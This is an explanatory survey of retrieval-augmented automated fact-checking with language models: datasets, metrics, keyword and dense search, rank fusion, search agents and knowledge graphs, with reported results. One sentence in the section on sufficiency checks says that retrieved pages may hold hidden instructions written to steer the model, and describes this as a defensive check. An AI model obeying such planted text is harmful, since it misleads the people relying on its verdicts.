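# Grounding language-model fact checks in retrieved knowledge bases and web search: benefits and risks

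## Why give a language model outside text before it judges a claim?

Automated fact-checking uses software to assess whether a statement is true. Many current systems use a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make that assessment. The model can answer from what it learned in training, or it can first be given text from an encyclopedia, a database, an archive of published fact-checks or the live web. Searching for this text is called retrieval, and using it to help the model answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

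A claim is a single statement that someone can judge true or false, such as "Fiji's largest island is Kauai." The verdict is the label a system gives it, usually supported, refuted or not enough information; the last counts as an abstention. Evidence is text that bears on the claim, even if it doesn't look much like it. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) gives the Fiji example, which is refuted by the sentence "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" though the claim never mentions Hawaii. Another claim in the paper, that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, needs evidence from two Wikipedia pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and one that gives the county's population rank.

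In a closed-book judgement, the model is given the claim and little else. For example, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave their models the statement, the name of whoever made it and a list of permitted labels. With retrieval, the same model is also given an evidence packet, a limited set of passages found by a search and added to the prompt. The model in this role is called the judge. Retrieval doesn't change what the judge learned in training, so its verdict can draw on both that and the packet, and a correct verdict doesn't by itself show that the packet helped.

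### What training leaves out

A language model's training data end at a cutoff date, and the model has no record of anything later. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists August 2025 as the cutoff for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Without outside text, a judge built on that model can only guess at the result of a November 2025 election.

Language models are not always less accurate on claims made after their training cutoff. *RealFactBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model with a stated cutoff in October 2023, scored 70.07% accuracy on samples from before 2024 and 48.74% on the newest ones. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) reports the reverse for the same model, with 72.57% on claims from before the cutoff and 80.45% on later ones. The two sets of claims differ in many ways, but part of the explanation is probably that a new claim can rest on older facts,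 as when a rumour from 2025 concerns a speech from 2019.

He and colleagues tried to measure how often that happens. They collected 901 English-language claims from the last quarter of 2025 and asked six models to write a fact-checking article on each from memory. They then compared the evidence in those articles with the evidence in articles by professional fact-checkers. By this test, the models could perhaps have answered 17.09% to 29.30% of the new claims without search. The test is rough (two of the similarity scores behind it agreed with human annotators on 75.6% and 82.2% of a sample), but it suggests that a good share of "new" misinformation is old material.

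The cutoff date is also imprecise. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's real cutoff may be a few months later than the stated one, which may cover only the main training text and not the user feedback that developers add afterwards. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports several models with more than one partial cutoff. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall notable world events, accuracy dropped for the years 2023 to 2025, when most of the tested models had their cutoffs. Most models also refused more questions about those years, which is better than guessing.

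Language models can get local facts wrong even when they have learned them in training. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam cut its provinces from 63 to 34 and abolished all 696 of its districts, which changed almost every address in the country. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models on the changes. At least 20 had learned about the reform, but when asked undated questions about old addresses, 14 of those 20 gave only the new province in at most 11% of their answers. These 14 gave only the old province in 14% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. Adding a date to the question restored the correct answer, in the best case every time. So a model can have learned the current fact and still not use it unprompted. The study used questions rather than claims to verify, but a model with the same habit would presumably mark a correct new address as wrong when checking a claim.

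Fetched text can supply the current map, provided that the search does not also bring back the old one. When Phan and Nguyen gave models old and new passages side by side, small models that had never learned of the reform still gave outdated answers 14–30% of the time. For five models that knew of it, the figure was 0–5%. (Those five also differed in size or maker, so knowledge of the reform may not be the whole explanation.)

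Retrieval also gives readers evidence to inspect. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, publishes a list of sources with every ruling to help readers "judge for themselves whether they agree with the ruling" (Adair, 2013, *Principles of PolitiFact*). A model working without outside text can't provide such evidence, since any explanation it gives comes from the same memory as its verdict. A system with retrieval can at least show the passage it used, so readers can open the page and check whether it supports the verdict.

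The risk is that the model may rely on whatever text it receives. If the search returns a hoax, an outdated page or an article about a different event, a model that would have judged the claim correctly on its own can get it wrong.

### Where the test claims come from

Most experiments on this trade-off use one of a few collections of labeled claims, and the collections differ enough that a score on one is a poor guide to the score on another.

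FEVER, a 2018 dataset, contains 185,445 claims. Annotators turned sentences from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages into short claims, then altered the claims, for instance by negating them or swapping in a similar person or place. Other annotators, who did not see the source sentence, labelled each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". For the first two labels, they also marked the sentences that supported or refuted the claim. Only evidence from Wikipedia counts. If the only evidence is that Shakira is a Colombian singer, "Shakira is Canadian" should be labelled "not enough info", because people can hold two citizenships. Thorne and colleagues' first system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but only 31.87% when it also had to provide the right evidence, so a fair number of its correct labels rested on the wrong sentences or on none.

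A year later the same group ran a contest, FEVER 2.0, which still used Wikipedia as the reference text. Some teams wrote new claims designed to make other teams' systems fail, for example by replacing "in 2001" with "4 years before 2005". Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019) report in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task* that every system lost points. Before one team repaired its system, the best scores were 68.46% on the ordinary test set and 37.31% on the hostile claims.

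*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) presents a dataset of 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. It was built to avoid invented claims such as "Shakira is Canadian", which few people need to check. Annotators broke each check down into questions and answered them from web pages. They labelled each claim as supported, refuted, not enough evidence, or conflicting evidence/cherry-picking, which covers claims that are technically true but mislead by omission. Annotators could not cite the fact-check itself, and their search tool showed only documents from before the date of the claim. Still, about 6% of answers in the development portion (500 claims for tuning systems) come from a fact-checking site, mostly because another organisation had already covered the same claim.

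AVeriTeC comes with a store of roughly 1,000 web documents per claim, so that teams can run repeatable experiments without live search. The store always contains the pages the annotators relied on, some of which may have vanished from the open web, so evidence is somewhat easier to find there. The labels are also imperfect. Rothermel, Braun and colleagues (2024), in *INFACT*, reviewed 20 cases where their system disagreed with the official label and judged that in more than half, the label was debatable or the system's answer was also valid. For instance, one claim officially labeled as supported places the politician Nate McMurray in Grand Island, Nebraska, but he served in Grand Island, New York.

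PolitiFact's rulings form the other large body of real claims. The site uses six ratings. True means accurate with nothing significant missing, and Mostly True means accurate but in need of clarification. Half True statements leave out important details or take things out of context, and Mostly False statements contain an element of truth but ignore critical facts. The lowest two ratings are False and Pants on Fire, which differ only in that a Pants on Fire claim is also ridiculous, a judgment that evidence can't fully settle. Adair adds that each ruling is based on the information available at the time, so a model reading today's web may have good grounds to disagree with a ruling from 2009.

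### Accuracy, balanced accuracy and macro F1

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference label, is a simple measure that is easy to inflate. If 66 of 100 claims are false and 34 are true, a program that answers "false" every time, without reading the claims, scores 66% accuracy.

Balanced accuracy prevents a program from scoring well by giving every claim the same verdict. It is the average of the accuracy on true claims and the accuracy on false claims. A program that calls every claim false gets 100% of the false claims right and 0% of the true ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as expected from random guessing.

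Macro F1 also averages over labels, but it looks at mistakes in both directions. For each label, precision is the share of the program's uses of that label that were right, and recall is the share of the claims with that label that the program caught. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "false", the constant program has a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 0.80. For "true" its F1 is 0. The average, macro F1, is 0.40. Compare a second program that gets 44 of the 66 false claims right and 22 of the 34 true ones:

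| Program | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "false" | 66% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Gets 44 of 66 false and 22 of 34 true claims right | 66% | 66% | 0.64 |

On accuracy alone the two look identical.

Fact-checkers mostly pick claims they suspect are wrong. In AVeriTeC, 62% of test claims and 61% of development claims are labelled "refuted". When Rothermel and colleagues asked GPT-4o in 2024 for a verdict on the development claims in a single closed-book prompt, it scored 52.6%, less than the 61% it would have scored by answering "refuted" for all 500 claims.

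Macro F1 falls as the number of labels grows, which can make comparisons between tasks misleading. *From Articles to Premises* (2026) reports that always choosing the most common label scores 0.39 with two labels and 0.10 with five. DeVerna and colleagues report closed-book macro F1 of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on PolitiFact's six ratings, and they cite an earlier result of nearly 70% accuracy for GPT-3 on PolitiFact claims sorted into true and false. The newer scores are lower because the task was harder and the measure stricter, not because models had got worse. Giving the same answer every time can't score above 0.17 on six labels, so the better closed-book models had learned something, while the worst had learned very little.

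### What to ask of a reported gain

To interpret a report that retrieval improved verdicts, a reader needs to know the baseline, the source of the retrieved text, and the age of the claims.

The measured benefit of outside text depends on the baseline. The system that Rothermel and colleagues built has GPT-4o write ten questions about a claim, search the AVeriTeC store for answers and then give a verdict. It reached 72.4% accuracy, nearly 20 points above a single prompt with no evidence. When they removed the search and had the model answer its own questions from memory, it still scored 71.0%. The search therefore added only 1.4 points, or seven claims out of 500, and most of the gain came from making the model work through the questions. With Llama 3, an open model from Meta, adding the evidence lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 61.8%. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may behave differently,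 but later work still uses the single-prompt baseline. *ClaimCheck* (2025) lists GPT-4o without evidence at 53.2% and the full system at 72.4% in the same table, and anyone who read only that table would attribute the whole difference to the search.

A Wikipedia paragraph, a page from the open web and a published fact-check of the same claim help a model in very different ways. DeVerna and colleagues gave their models summaries of PolitiFact articles along with PolitiFact's verdicts. Any improvement from these summaries mostly shows that a model can find and repeat a professional's answer, which is useful when that answer exists.

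A claim's age matters because the model may already have learned about old claims in training. The newest claim in AVeriTeC's development portion dates from October 31, 2020, years before the training cutoff of any current model. A study by He and colleagues found that models with search scored up to 11.34 points higher in macro F1 (on a scale of 100) on claims they could probably have answered from memory than on the rest, and that such claims can change the models' ranking. Some of that gap may exist only because familiar claims are easier. *CAAFC* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. A checker built on Llama 3.3 and given outside evidence did about as well on 196 claims from after that model's release as on older ones. Claims that are only hours old pose a different difficulty, since the web may hold little about them beyond the claim itself. DeVerna and colleagues say they did not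 test breaking news.

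## How is evidence found and put in front of the model?

A system with retrieval follows much the same steps whether a claim is old or new. It turns the claim into a search query, runs one or more searches, merges the results into a single list, reorders it, cuts it down to an evidence packet and passes the packet to the judge. Designs differ mostly in what they do when the first search isn't enough.

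Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, use an invented claim to show why one search can fall short: "The founder of Acme was born in France." A judge needs three passages to confirm it:

- Mira founded Acme.
- Mira was born in Alder.
- Alder is a city in France.

The claim doesn't mention "Mira" or "Alder". A search on its wording will probably find the passage about Acme, but the passage on Mira's birthplace shares only the word "born" with the claim, and the passage on Alder's location shares only "France".

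### From claim to query

The simplest query is the claim itself, but this works badly when the claim depends on its context. "Joe Biden's income has increased recently", an example from Rothermel and colleagues, could refer to any of several years. InFact, the system they built in 2024, therefore has the model first rewrite the claim using its author, its date and the web address where it appeared. *ClaimCheck* does the same but tells the model to use only those details, because a small model may add invented facts if it draws on its memory.

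The rewriting made little difference to InFact. With GPT-4o, omitting this step lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC by only 0.6 points, or three claims out of 500. InFact also has the model turn each question into search queries. Compared with searching for the literal question, this raised accuracy by 2.2 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 3.2 points with Llama 3.

### Keyword search and dense search

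Keyword search finds passages that contain the words of the query. The standard ranking formula, BM25, gives a passage points for each query word in it and adds them up. For one word:

points = rarity × f / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L))

Here f is how many times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. Rarity is higher for words that few passages contain. The settings k and b are often around 1.2 and 0.75. With those values, the fraction in a passage of average length is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two and 0.89 for ten, so repeating "Acme" can raise a page's score only so far. In a passage twice as long as average, one occurrence gives only 0.32, since a long text is more likely to contain any given word by chance.

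The system that Pavlíček and colleagues tested puts the claim in lower case, drops common words and accepts any passage that contains at least one of the remaining words. For the Acme claim, those are "founder", "acme", "born" and "france". "Acme" is rare, so the passage about Mira founding it should rank high, even if the index doesn't treat "founder" and "founded" as the same word. "Born" and "france" are much less useful for finding Mira's birthplace, because they also match passages about a huge number of other people. The team's largest store holds 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia, and each search returns at most 40, so the passage about her birthplace may not be among them.

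Dense search compares meanings instead of words. A small model called an encoder turns each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers (768 of them in this system), and does the same for the claim. Its training pushes texts with similar meanings towards similar lists. The search then ranks passages by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom is the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. Two lists that point in the same direction score 1, and two at right angles score 0. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) each have length 5, so they score 24/25, or 0.96.

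Dense search easily matches "founder" with "founded" or "set up". It is weaker on rare names and exact figures, which keyword search handles well. Neither method is well suited to finding the Alder passage, because a sentence about where a city lies doesn't resemble a claim about a company's founder in wording or meaning.

The amount of text each embedding covers also matters. Pavlíček and colleagues embed two sentences at a time. Rothermel and colleagues embed whole documents, cut off at about 8,000 tokens (word pieces), and rank them by straight-line distance instead of cosine. They judged this better than BM25 after looking at the results, but did not measure the difference. A single embedding of a long article can easily obscure the one sentence a fact-check needs.

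### Merging the lists

Many systems run both BM25 and dense search and combine the results. Adding the raw scores doesn't work, because a BM25 score can be any size while cosine similarity never exceeds 1. *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B* (2026) describes a biomedical question-answering system that rescales both scores, then weights BM25 at 0.6 and dense search at 0.4. The result still depends on how each set of scores is spread out.

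Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed ignoring the scores and using only the ranks. Each list gives a passage 1/(60 + rank) points, and the passage's final score is the sum over the lists. They counted ranks from one. Pavlíček and colleagues count from zero, so the top passage on a list gets 1/60:

| Rank in one list | Rank in the other | Sum | Score |
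|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1/60 + 1/64 | 0.0323 |
| 39 | 39 | 1/99 + 1/99 | 0.0202 |
| 0 | absent | 1/60 | 0.0167 |
| 1 | absent | 1/61 | 0.0164 |

This formula strongly favors passages that appear on both lists. A passage ranked fortieth on both scores higher than one ranked first on only one list. That usually makes sense, but it lowers the ranking of a passage like the one about Alder, which keyword search might find through "France" while dense search misses it.

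The constant 60 came from a pilot experiment. It makes first place worth less than 2% more than second. Without it, first place would be worth twice as much as second, and one bad ranking could push its first result to the top of the combined list. The exact value isn't critical. On one test collection, Cormack and colleagues measured a ranking score of 0.2072 with a constant of 0, 0.2145 with 60 and 0.2098 with 500.

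The benefit of merging keyword and dense search results varies. *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate* (2025) describes rank fusion as the default in many retrieval systems and reports that combined search consistently beats either method alone. In the comparison it cites, a combination scored 0.485 on a ranking measure, against 0.429 for BM25. But the keyword half of that combination used word weights learned by a model and scored 0.477 on its own, so merging added very little. Pavlíček and colleagues found no gain over dense search alone on Wikipedia. Of 128 FEVER and FEVER 2.0 claims with known evidence, keyword search delivered all the necessary sentences to the judge for 86, dense search for 111, and the two together for 109.

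### Reranking and the packet

The merged list then goes to a reranker, which processes the claim and one passage together. This allows a finer comparison than an encoder, which processes them separately. Separate processing lets the builder compute the passage embeddings in advance. A reranker has to run again for every new pair, so it is practical for 40 candidates but not for 20 million passages.

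The reranker does not help with the Acme problem because it compares each passage only with the claim, not with the other passages. "Alder is a city in France" is relevant only if you already know that Mira was born in Alder, and the reranker scores the passage without that information.

Systems then limit how much of the retrieved evidence the model receives. Pavlíček and colleagues' system provides at most eight passages, with up to 2,400 characters each and 16,000 in total, so fewer fit when the passages are long. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) gives its judge three passages after a single search, while ClaimCheck keeps adding evidence and truncates it at the model's maximum input length.

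A packet can also get worse as the search goes on. After each search, Pavlíček and colleagues' program selects a new packet from everything found so far, again by comparing passages with the original claim. A new passage can therefore replace one that the judge still needs.

Finally, the judge gets the claim and the packet. In this system, it returns a verdict, a justification and a list of the passages it cites. It also marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, with a confidence from 0 to 1, and estimates how much of the claim the evidence covers. If the verdict is supported or refuted, the program checks that the judge marked at least one passage the same way with a confidence of 0.6 or more. Otherwise, it changes the verdict to not enough information. This guards against verdicts without evidence, but it suits the Acme claim poorly, because a judge could reasonably mark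 all three passages as partial support and the program would then overturn a correct verdict.

### One search, or a check after each

The simplest design searches once, using the claim as the only query, and passes the resulting packet to the judge. No model is involved before that step. If a piece of evidence is missing, the system doesn't search again. The combined search failed to retrieve the full evidence for 19 of the 128 Wikipedia claims, although the store contained it. In such cases, the judge has to abstain or fill the gap from memory.

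After each search, a sufficiency check gives the model the claim and the evidence found so far. The model either judges the evidence sufficient or writes a query for what is missing. Pavlíček and colleagues allow up to three searches this way. If the first search found that Mira founded Acme and was born in Alder, the model can then search for the country Alder is in. Before running the new query, the program checks its length, compares it with earlier queries and looks for hidden instructions, since a retrieved page may contain text written to steer the model.

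*FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) lets the model skip the search. The model starts with no evidence and answers immediately if it is confident. Otherwise, it writes a Google query and uses the results in the next round. After a set number of searches, it must decide. It can only answer true or false, so it can't abstain.

Letting the model decide when to search depends on its confidence being reliable, and the FIRE experiments give some reason to doubt that it is. On one test set, GPT-4o-mini judged most claims without searching when it could write out its reasoning first, but searched at least once for most claims when it couldn't. The model had the same knowledge both times, so whether it searched depended partly on the format of the prompt. However, forcing it to search at least once or twice didn't improve its verdicts. When Xie and colleagues reviewed 135 errors by hand, they traced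 16 to wrong facts in the model's memory and 30 to outside evidence that was missing, incomplete or wrong.

The models also kept writing nearly the same query, even after instructions to look for something new. A prompt asking for more variety didn't help. A rule that stopped the process after two very similar queries or sets of results in a row reduced the number of searches without lowering accuracy.

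These were 2024 models, but the design is still in use. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested a version in which the model triggered a second search on 16 of 63 AVeriTeC claims and 17 of 55 climate claims. Accuracy rose on AVeriTeC and fell on the climate claims, but the samples are too small to conclude much from either change. *RW-Post* (2026) applies the same idea to social media posts with pictures. Its system adds a reverse image search and starts another round when the model reports low confidence. In any of these systems, a model that is wrong but highly confident will stop searching early.

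### Questions written in advance

In InFact and ClaimCheck, the model writes a list of questions about the claim, and the system then searches for an answer to each. The judge receives mainly these questions and answers, not the original passages.

InFact always writes ten questions. For each query it retrieves the five closest documents, then goes through the results from most to least similar until the model finds an answer, and moves on to the next question. If it finds an answer on an unreliable page, it never checks the better pages ranked below. In a review of 20 cases, Rothermel and colleagues clearly attributed six errors to InFact, and unreliable sources were among the causes.

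*ClaimCheck* does not fix the number of questions, on the grounds that a quota produces near-duplicates that retrieve the same pages. For each question, it goes through the top five web pages in order. The model can take an answer from a page, save the page as relevant even though it doesn't answer the question, or reject it. InFact drops a question that it can't answer, while ClaimCheck passes on to the judge that no answer was found. ClaimCheck's approach seems better, since the judge has less reason to abstain when this information is missing.

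Before generating any questions, ClaimCheck searches 17 trusted sites for an existing fact-check of the claim. If the model classifies one as relevant, the system passes a summary of it to the judge and skips the questions. The risk is that the fact-check covers a similar claim that differs in an important detail.

The Acme claim shows the main weakness of planning questions in advance. The model can write "Who founded Acme?" and "Where was the founder of Acme born?" before any search. It can't write "Is Alder in France?", because no search has returned the name Alder yet. Pavlíček and colleagues tested two remedies. In one, the model writes up to three questions, searches for each, and then gets one follow-up query for each question still unanswered. In the other, it plans up to four linked steps. The system searches for "Where was Mira born?" only after "Who founded Acme?" has produced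 the name Mira, with a quotation that the program can find in the source.

Linked steps suit the Acme claim perfectly in theory, but they gave the model many more chances to make mistakes, because the plan, every answer and every quotation had to be in the correct form. This step failed in 154 of 879 runs. The model was small, with 9 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

### Search agents

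A search agent chooses each step as it goes instead of following a fixed sequence. The model gets a claim and some tools, calls one, reads the result, and then either makes another call or stops. With the Acme claim, it could look up the founder, learn about Mira, look her up and then look up Alder.

*OpenFC* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current example built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The agent takes a claim and its date and returns a verdict with a short explanation. It has one tool that searches the web and another that fetches a page, which a second model summarises based on the agent's stated goal. Summarising keeps the text short, but any mistake in the summary becomes part of the agent's evidence. The agent can make up to 30 tool calls per claim. The finished version averaged 9.07, with 6.72 searches and 2.35 page visits.

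The same model without this training used only 2.28. Wang and colleagues first taught the model to investigate using 4,361 worked examples. A mid-sized model had produced these while a stronger one, GPT-5.1, reviewed nearly every step before it ran. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises on claims and earns rewards. A correct verdict earned 1 point. Efficient searching could add up to 0.15, but only in runs with more than three tool calls, so that the agent couldn't earn the bonus by barely searching. In a test on numerical claims, reinforcement learning cut the share of queries and page visits that were exact repeats from 8.27% to 0.19%.

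The reward does not depend on whether the evidence supports the verdict, so an agent that reaches the right answer gets the same reward even if the page it found does not support that answer.

Other agents have more tools. The one in *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) has instructions to search the web first, then search scholarly papers for claims about research and run code for claims that involve a calculation. After up to eight rounds, it returns a verdict with a confidence score and, optionally, source references.

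Pavlíček and colleagues' agent can run keyword, dense or combined searches, read and rerank passages, and choose which ones to pass to a separate judge. Searching all of Wikipedia, it found the complete evidence for 98 of the 128 claims but passed it on for only 85, whereas a single pass had delivered it for 109. The agent also often failed to finish properly. Of 293 investigations across all the claims, 103 reached the step limit and 71 ended because the agent repeated an action. The agent again used the 9-billion-parameter model.

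In long investigations, the agent may not see everything it has collected. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) describes an agent that has only a limited view of its evidence when it decides whether to continue. The order of the documents can affect what is in that view, and therefore when the agent stops.

### What the live web adds

A closed store gives the same results every time but can't contain yesterday's news, which live search can find. A search engine returns links with snippets, usually a sentence or two from each page, and a fact-checking system can use the snippets alone or read the full pages. FIRE bases its verdicts on snippets alone, which is quick, but a snippet can easily leave out a date or the sentence that reverses its meaning. ClaimCheck opens the pages and extracts their text. OpenFC's agent uses snippets to choose which pages to open.

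The builder of a fact-checking system that uses commercial web search doesn't control how pages are ranked. Fang and Mackenzie (2026), in *FactSearch*, point out that commercial search services don't disclose their ranking methods and that results can vary with the time, the user's location and the version of the service. The same claim can therefore be checked against different evidence next month, and if the verdict changes, it is hard to tell whether the search or the judge caused the change.

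Fang and Mackenzie's own system generates two queries per claim and sends them to five search engines, including Brave and DuckDuckGo, through open-source software on the user's own computer. It then gives the judge the combined snippets. The builder can choose the engines and see what each one returned, but each engine still determines which pages it returns and in what order. They accept that results will change as the web does.

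Searching today's web can compromise experiments on old claims, because it can return pages from after the claim, including fact-checks that give the answer. ClaimCheck removes pages posted or updated after the claim's date. OpenFC removes later pages and any without a clear publication date, and it blocks professional fact-checking sites altogether. Its date rule probably excludes some good evidence, such as undated government tables.

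## What do encyclopedias and knowledge graphs contribute?

Wikipedia and the databases built around it are the usual alternative to the open web. Volunteers edit the content, and anyone can download a copy. Wikidata, a sister project of Wikipedia, stores facts as three-part links, such as Arya Stark → creator → George R. R. Martin. A database of such links is called a knowledge graph, and the people, places and things it connects are called entities. DBpedia is another knowledge graph, with facts extracted from Wikipedia pages.

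### How a lookup works

*Hybrid Fact-Checking that Integrates Knowledge Graphs, Large Language Models* (Kolli, Rosenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical lookup, with the claim "Arya Stark was created by George R. R. Martin" as one example. The program finds the two names in the claim, matches each to an entry in Wikidata, a step called entity linking, and follows a cross-reference to DBpedia. It then fetches every DBpedia fact that involves either entity, apart from housekeeping data. Because a famous author has many such facts, a reranker scores each one against the claim and the program keeps the best five. GPT-4o mini receives the claim and the five facts and returns a verdict with a one-sentence reason. The verdict is easy in this example because the creator link in DBpedia matches the claim exactly.

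With an encyclopedia, the program links the names in the same way but fetches text from the entities' pages. It can also skip the linking and search the text directly.

A lookup depends heavily on linking a name to the right entry. *Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (2025) lists the query "Who won Paris" among a real service's failures, because it could refer to the Paris Masters, a tennis tournament, or to Paris–Roubaix, a cycling race. Suppose a post about the cycling race claims that a Dane won Paris. If the program links "Paris" to the tennis tournament, the packet will contain tennis champions, and the judge may refute a true claim. If the graph has no entry for this year's race, the program may use the general entry on Paris–Roubaix instead. The judge then gets correct information about where the race is held and when it began, but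 not about who won this year.

Knowledge graphs often lack the evidence to check claims about news, because they mostly store lasting attributes rather than recent events. Kolli and colleagues give the example "Eric Trump's father is banned from ever becoming president." Their program linked Eric Trump, "President" and "Father", but the judge abstained. A web search then found an article calling Donald Trump the President-Elect, which was enough to refute the claim.

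Language models can do the linking too, but they make their own mistakes. *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking* (2025) reports that its system sometimes chose an entity that was too broad, sometimes one that was too narrow, and sometimes none at all when the right one was on the list. These errors were about equally common, and they tended to occur when the model explained the entity at too much length. (Some apparent errors were faults in the test. One reference answer linked "Stefani" to Lady Gaga where Gwen Stefani fit better.)

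*GraphCheck* (2025) turns the claim itself into a small graph before checking it, and reports that the model often draws this graph incorrectly. For example, the model may treat an entity named in the claim as an unknown to be identified. *Verify-in-the-Graph* (2025) resolves ambiguous names gradually as evidence comes in, because one failed step in a fixed sequence can invalidate all the later ones.

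### An early test on fake news

Before it was common to add facts to a prompt, researchers tried building them into the model. In *Evaluation of Fake News Detection with Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models*, Whitehouse, Weyde and colleagues (2022) compared eight such models with the ordinary models they were built on. These were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, small language models from before the chatbot era. Some of the knowledge-enhanced models linked entities in each new text to a knowledge base, while others had learned the facts during training. The team trained every model on labelled examples and averaged the results of five runs.

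They used two datasets. LIAR contains about 12,800 statements with PolitiFact's six ratings, and the other has about 10,500 social media posts on COVID-19, labelled real or fake. These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

| Model | LIAR | COVID-19 posts |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no added knowledge | 26.36 | 97.51 |
| KnowBert, Wikipedia entities | 27.64 | 97.37 |
| KnowBert, Wikipedia entities and a dictionary database | 28.95 | 97.56 |
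| RoBERTa-large, no added knowledge | 27.36 | 97.92 |
| K-Adapter, facts | 28.63 | 97.92 |
| K-Adapter, sentence structure | 28.46 | 98.07 |
| K-Adapter, both | 27.45 | 98.11 |

On LIAR, all eight models beat their baselines, but only three by a statistically significant margin. One of those three was the K-Adapter version trained on sentence structure, which had no added facts about the world. It gained 1.10 points, the version with facts gained 1.27, and the version with both gained almost nothing. So the LIAR results are weaker evidence for the value of facts than they appear from the headline gain of 2.59 points.

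The way KnowBert links names to entities also affected its accuracy. It normally blends the 30 most likely entities for each name. When Whitehouse and colleagues limited the best version to one entity per name, accuracy fell from 28.95% to 27.31%, perhaps because each wrong link then had a larger effect.

On the COVID-19 posts, only three of the eight models improved, by at most 0.19 points. None of the four models that relied on Wikidata alone improved. The knowledge base lacked the term "COVID-19", and the entities that one model linked most often included "https" and "twitter". The posts were also too easy to classify without any facts, since 95.3% of the real ones contained a web link, compared with 42.3% of the fake ones. Labeling every post with a link as real and every other post as fake would give a balanced accuracy of 76.5%.

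### Graph first, web second

Current systems mostly leave the model alone and put the facts in the prompt. The one that Kolli and colleagues built tries DBpedia first and searches the web only if the judge abstains. In that case, the model rewrites the claim as three to five queries, Google returns up to 100 snippets, and a reranker keeps five. The team tested it on 1,000 FEVER claims, all labelled supported or refuted. With GPT-4o mini as the judge throughout, the results were:

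| Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (closed-book) | 0.826 | 0.790 | 0.801 |
| DBpedia only | 0.944 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| Web only | 0.912 | 0.908 | 0.909 |
| DBpedia, then web | 0.920 | 0.916 | 0.917 |

Using a small classifier as the judge in the web step raised F1 to 0.927, and using GPT-4.1 mini in both steps raised it to 0.931.

The knowledge graph was usually right when it gave an answer, but it often had none. Checking it before searching the web raised F1 by only 0.008. The more useful gain is probably fewer web searches, since the version with the small classifier needed them for only about 23% of claims.

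FEVER is a favourable test for this design because its claims and DBpedia's facts both come from Wikipedia. In one published example, the "fact" supporting a claim about the television series *Black Mirror* is the series' summary text. A random political claim is much less likely to have its answer in DBpedia.

The prompts also affect these results. In the graph step, the judge may refute a claim only if a fact clearly contradicts it, such as by using the relation "is not". Knowledge graphs rarely store negative facts, so a judge that follows this rule strictly will pass many false claims on to the web step. There, the prompt requires a choice between supported and refuted, so the system can't properly abstain. On a set of FEVER claims that included some labeled "not enough info", its accuracy was 70.2%.

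Kolli and colleagues argue that FEVER's labels are partly to blame. They took 150 claims labeled "not enough info" for which their system had found evidence. In over 70% of cases, at least one of two human annotators considered the evidence sufficient. Their explanation is plausible, because FEVER's labels are based only on Wikipedia and the system also searched the web. But the annotators could see the system's verdict next to the evidence, which may have swayed them, and their agreement was only moderate.

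Gong, Paris and colleagues (2026) tested a more flexible version of the same idea in *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking*. Their system starts from the entities in the claim and fetches the Wikidata facts around them. A language model selects the most relevant links, and the system follows those one step further. An agent then decides whether to expand the graph again, search the web or give a verdict. The system converts useful web sentences into the same three-part format as the Wikidata facts, but treats the Wikidata facts as more reliable.

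They also measured what each part contributes. HOVER contains claims that need up to four Wikipedia articles, and LIAR-New contains more recent PolitiFact claims. The scores are balanced accuracy in percent, with all labels reduced to two:

| Evidence | FEVER | HOVER | LIAR-New | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata only | 72.3 | 56.3 | 61.8 | 63.4 |
| Web only | 79.6 | 66.2 | 68.9 | 72.4 |
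| Both, without the agent | 85.4 | 66.6 | 69.0 | 69.4 |
| Both, with the tuned agent | 91.9 | 69.8 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Wikidata alone did worst on all four datasets, even on HOVER, where following links should help most. Without the agent, adding Wikidata to web search raised the score by 5.8 points on FEVER, made almost no difference on HOVER and LIAR-New, and lowered it by 3.0 points on AVeriTeC. The agent raised scores on all four datasets, but the results don't include an agent with web search alone. The nearest comparison is FIRE, which lets a model decide when to search Google and uses no knowledge graph. It scored 90.6% on FEVER and 72.8% on AVeriTeC in the same study.

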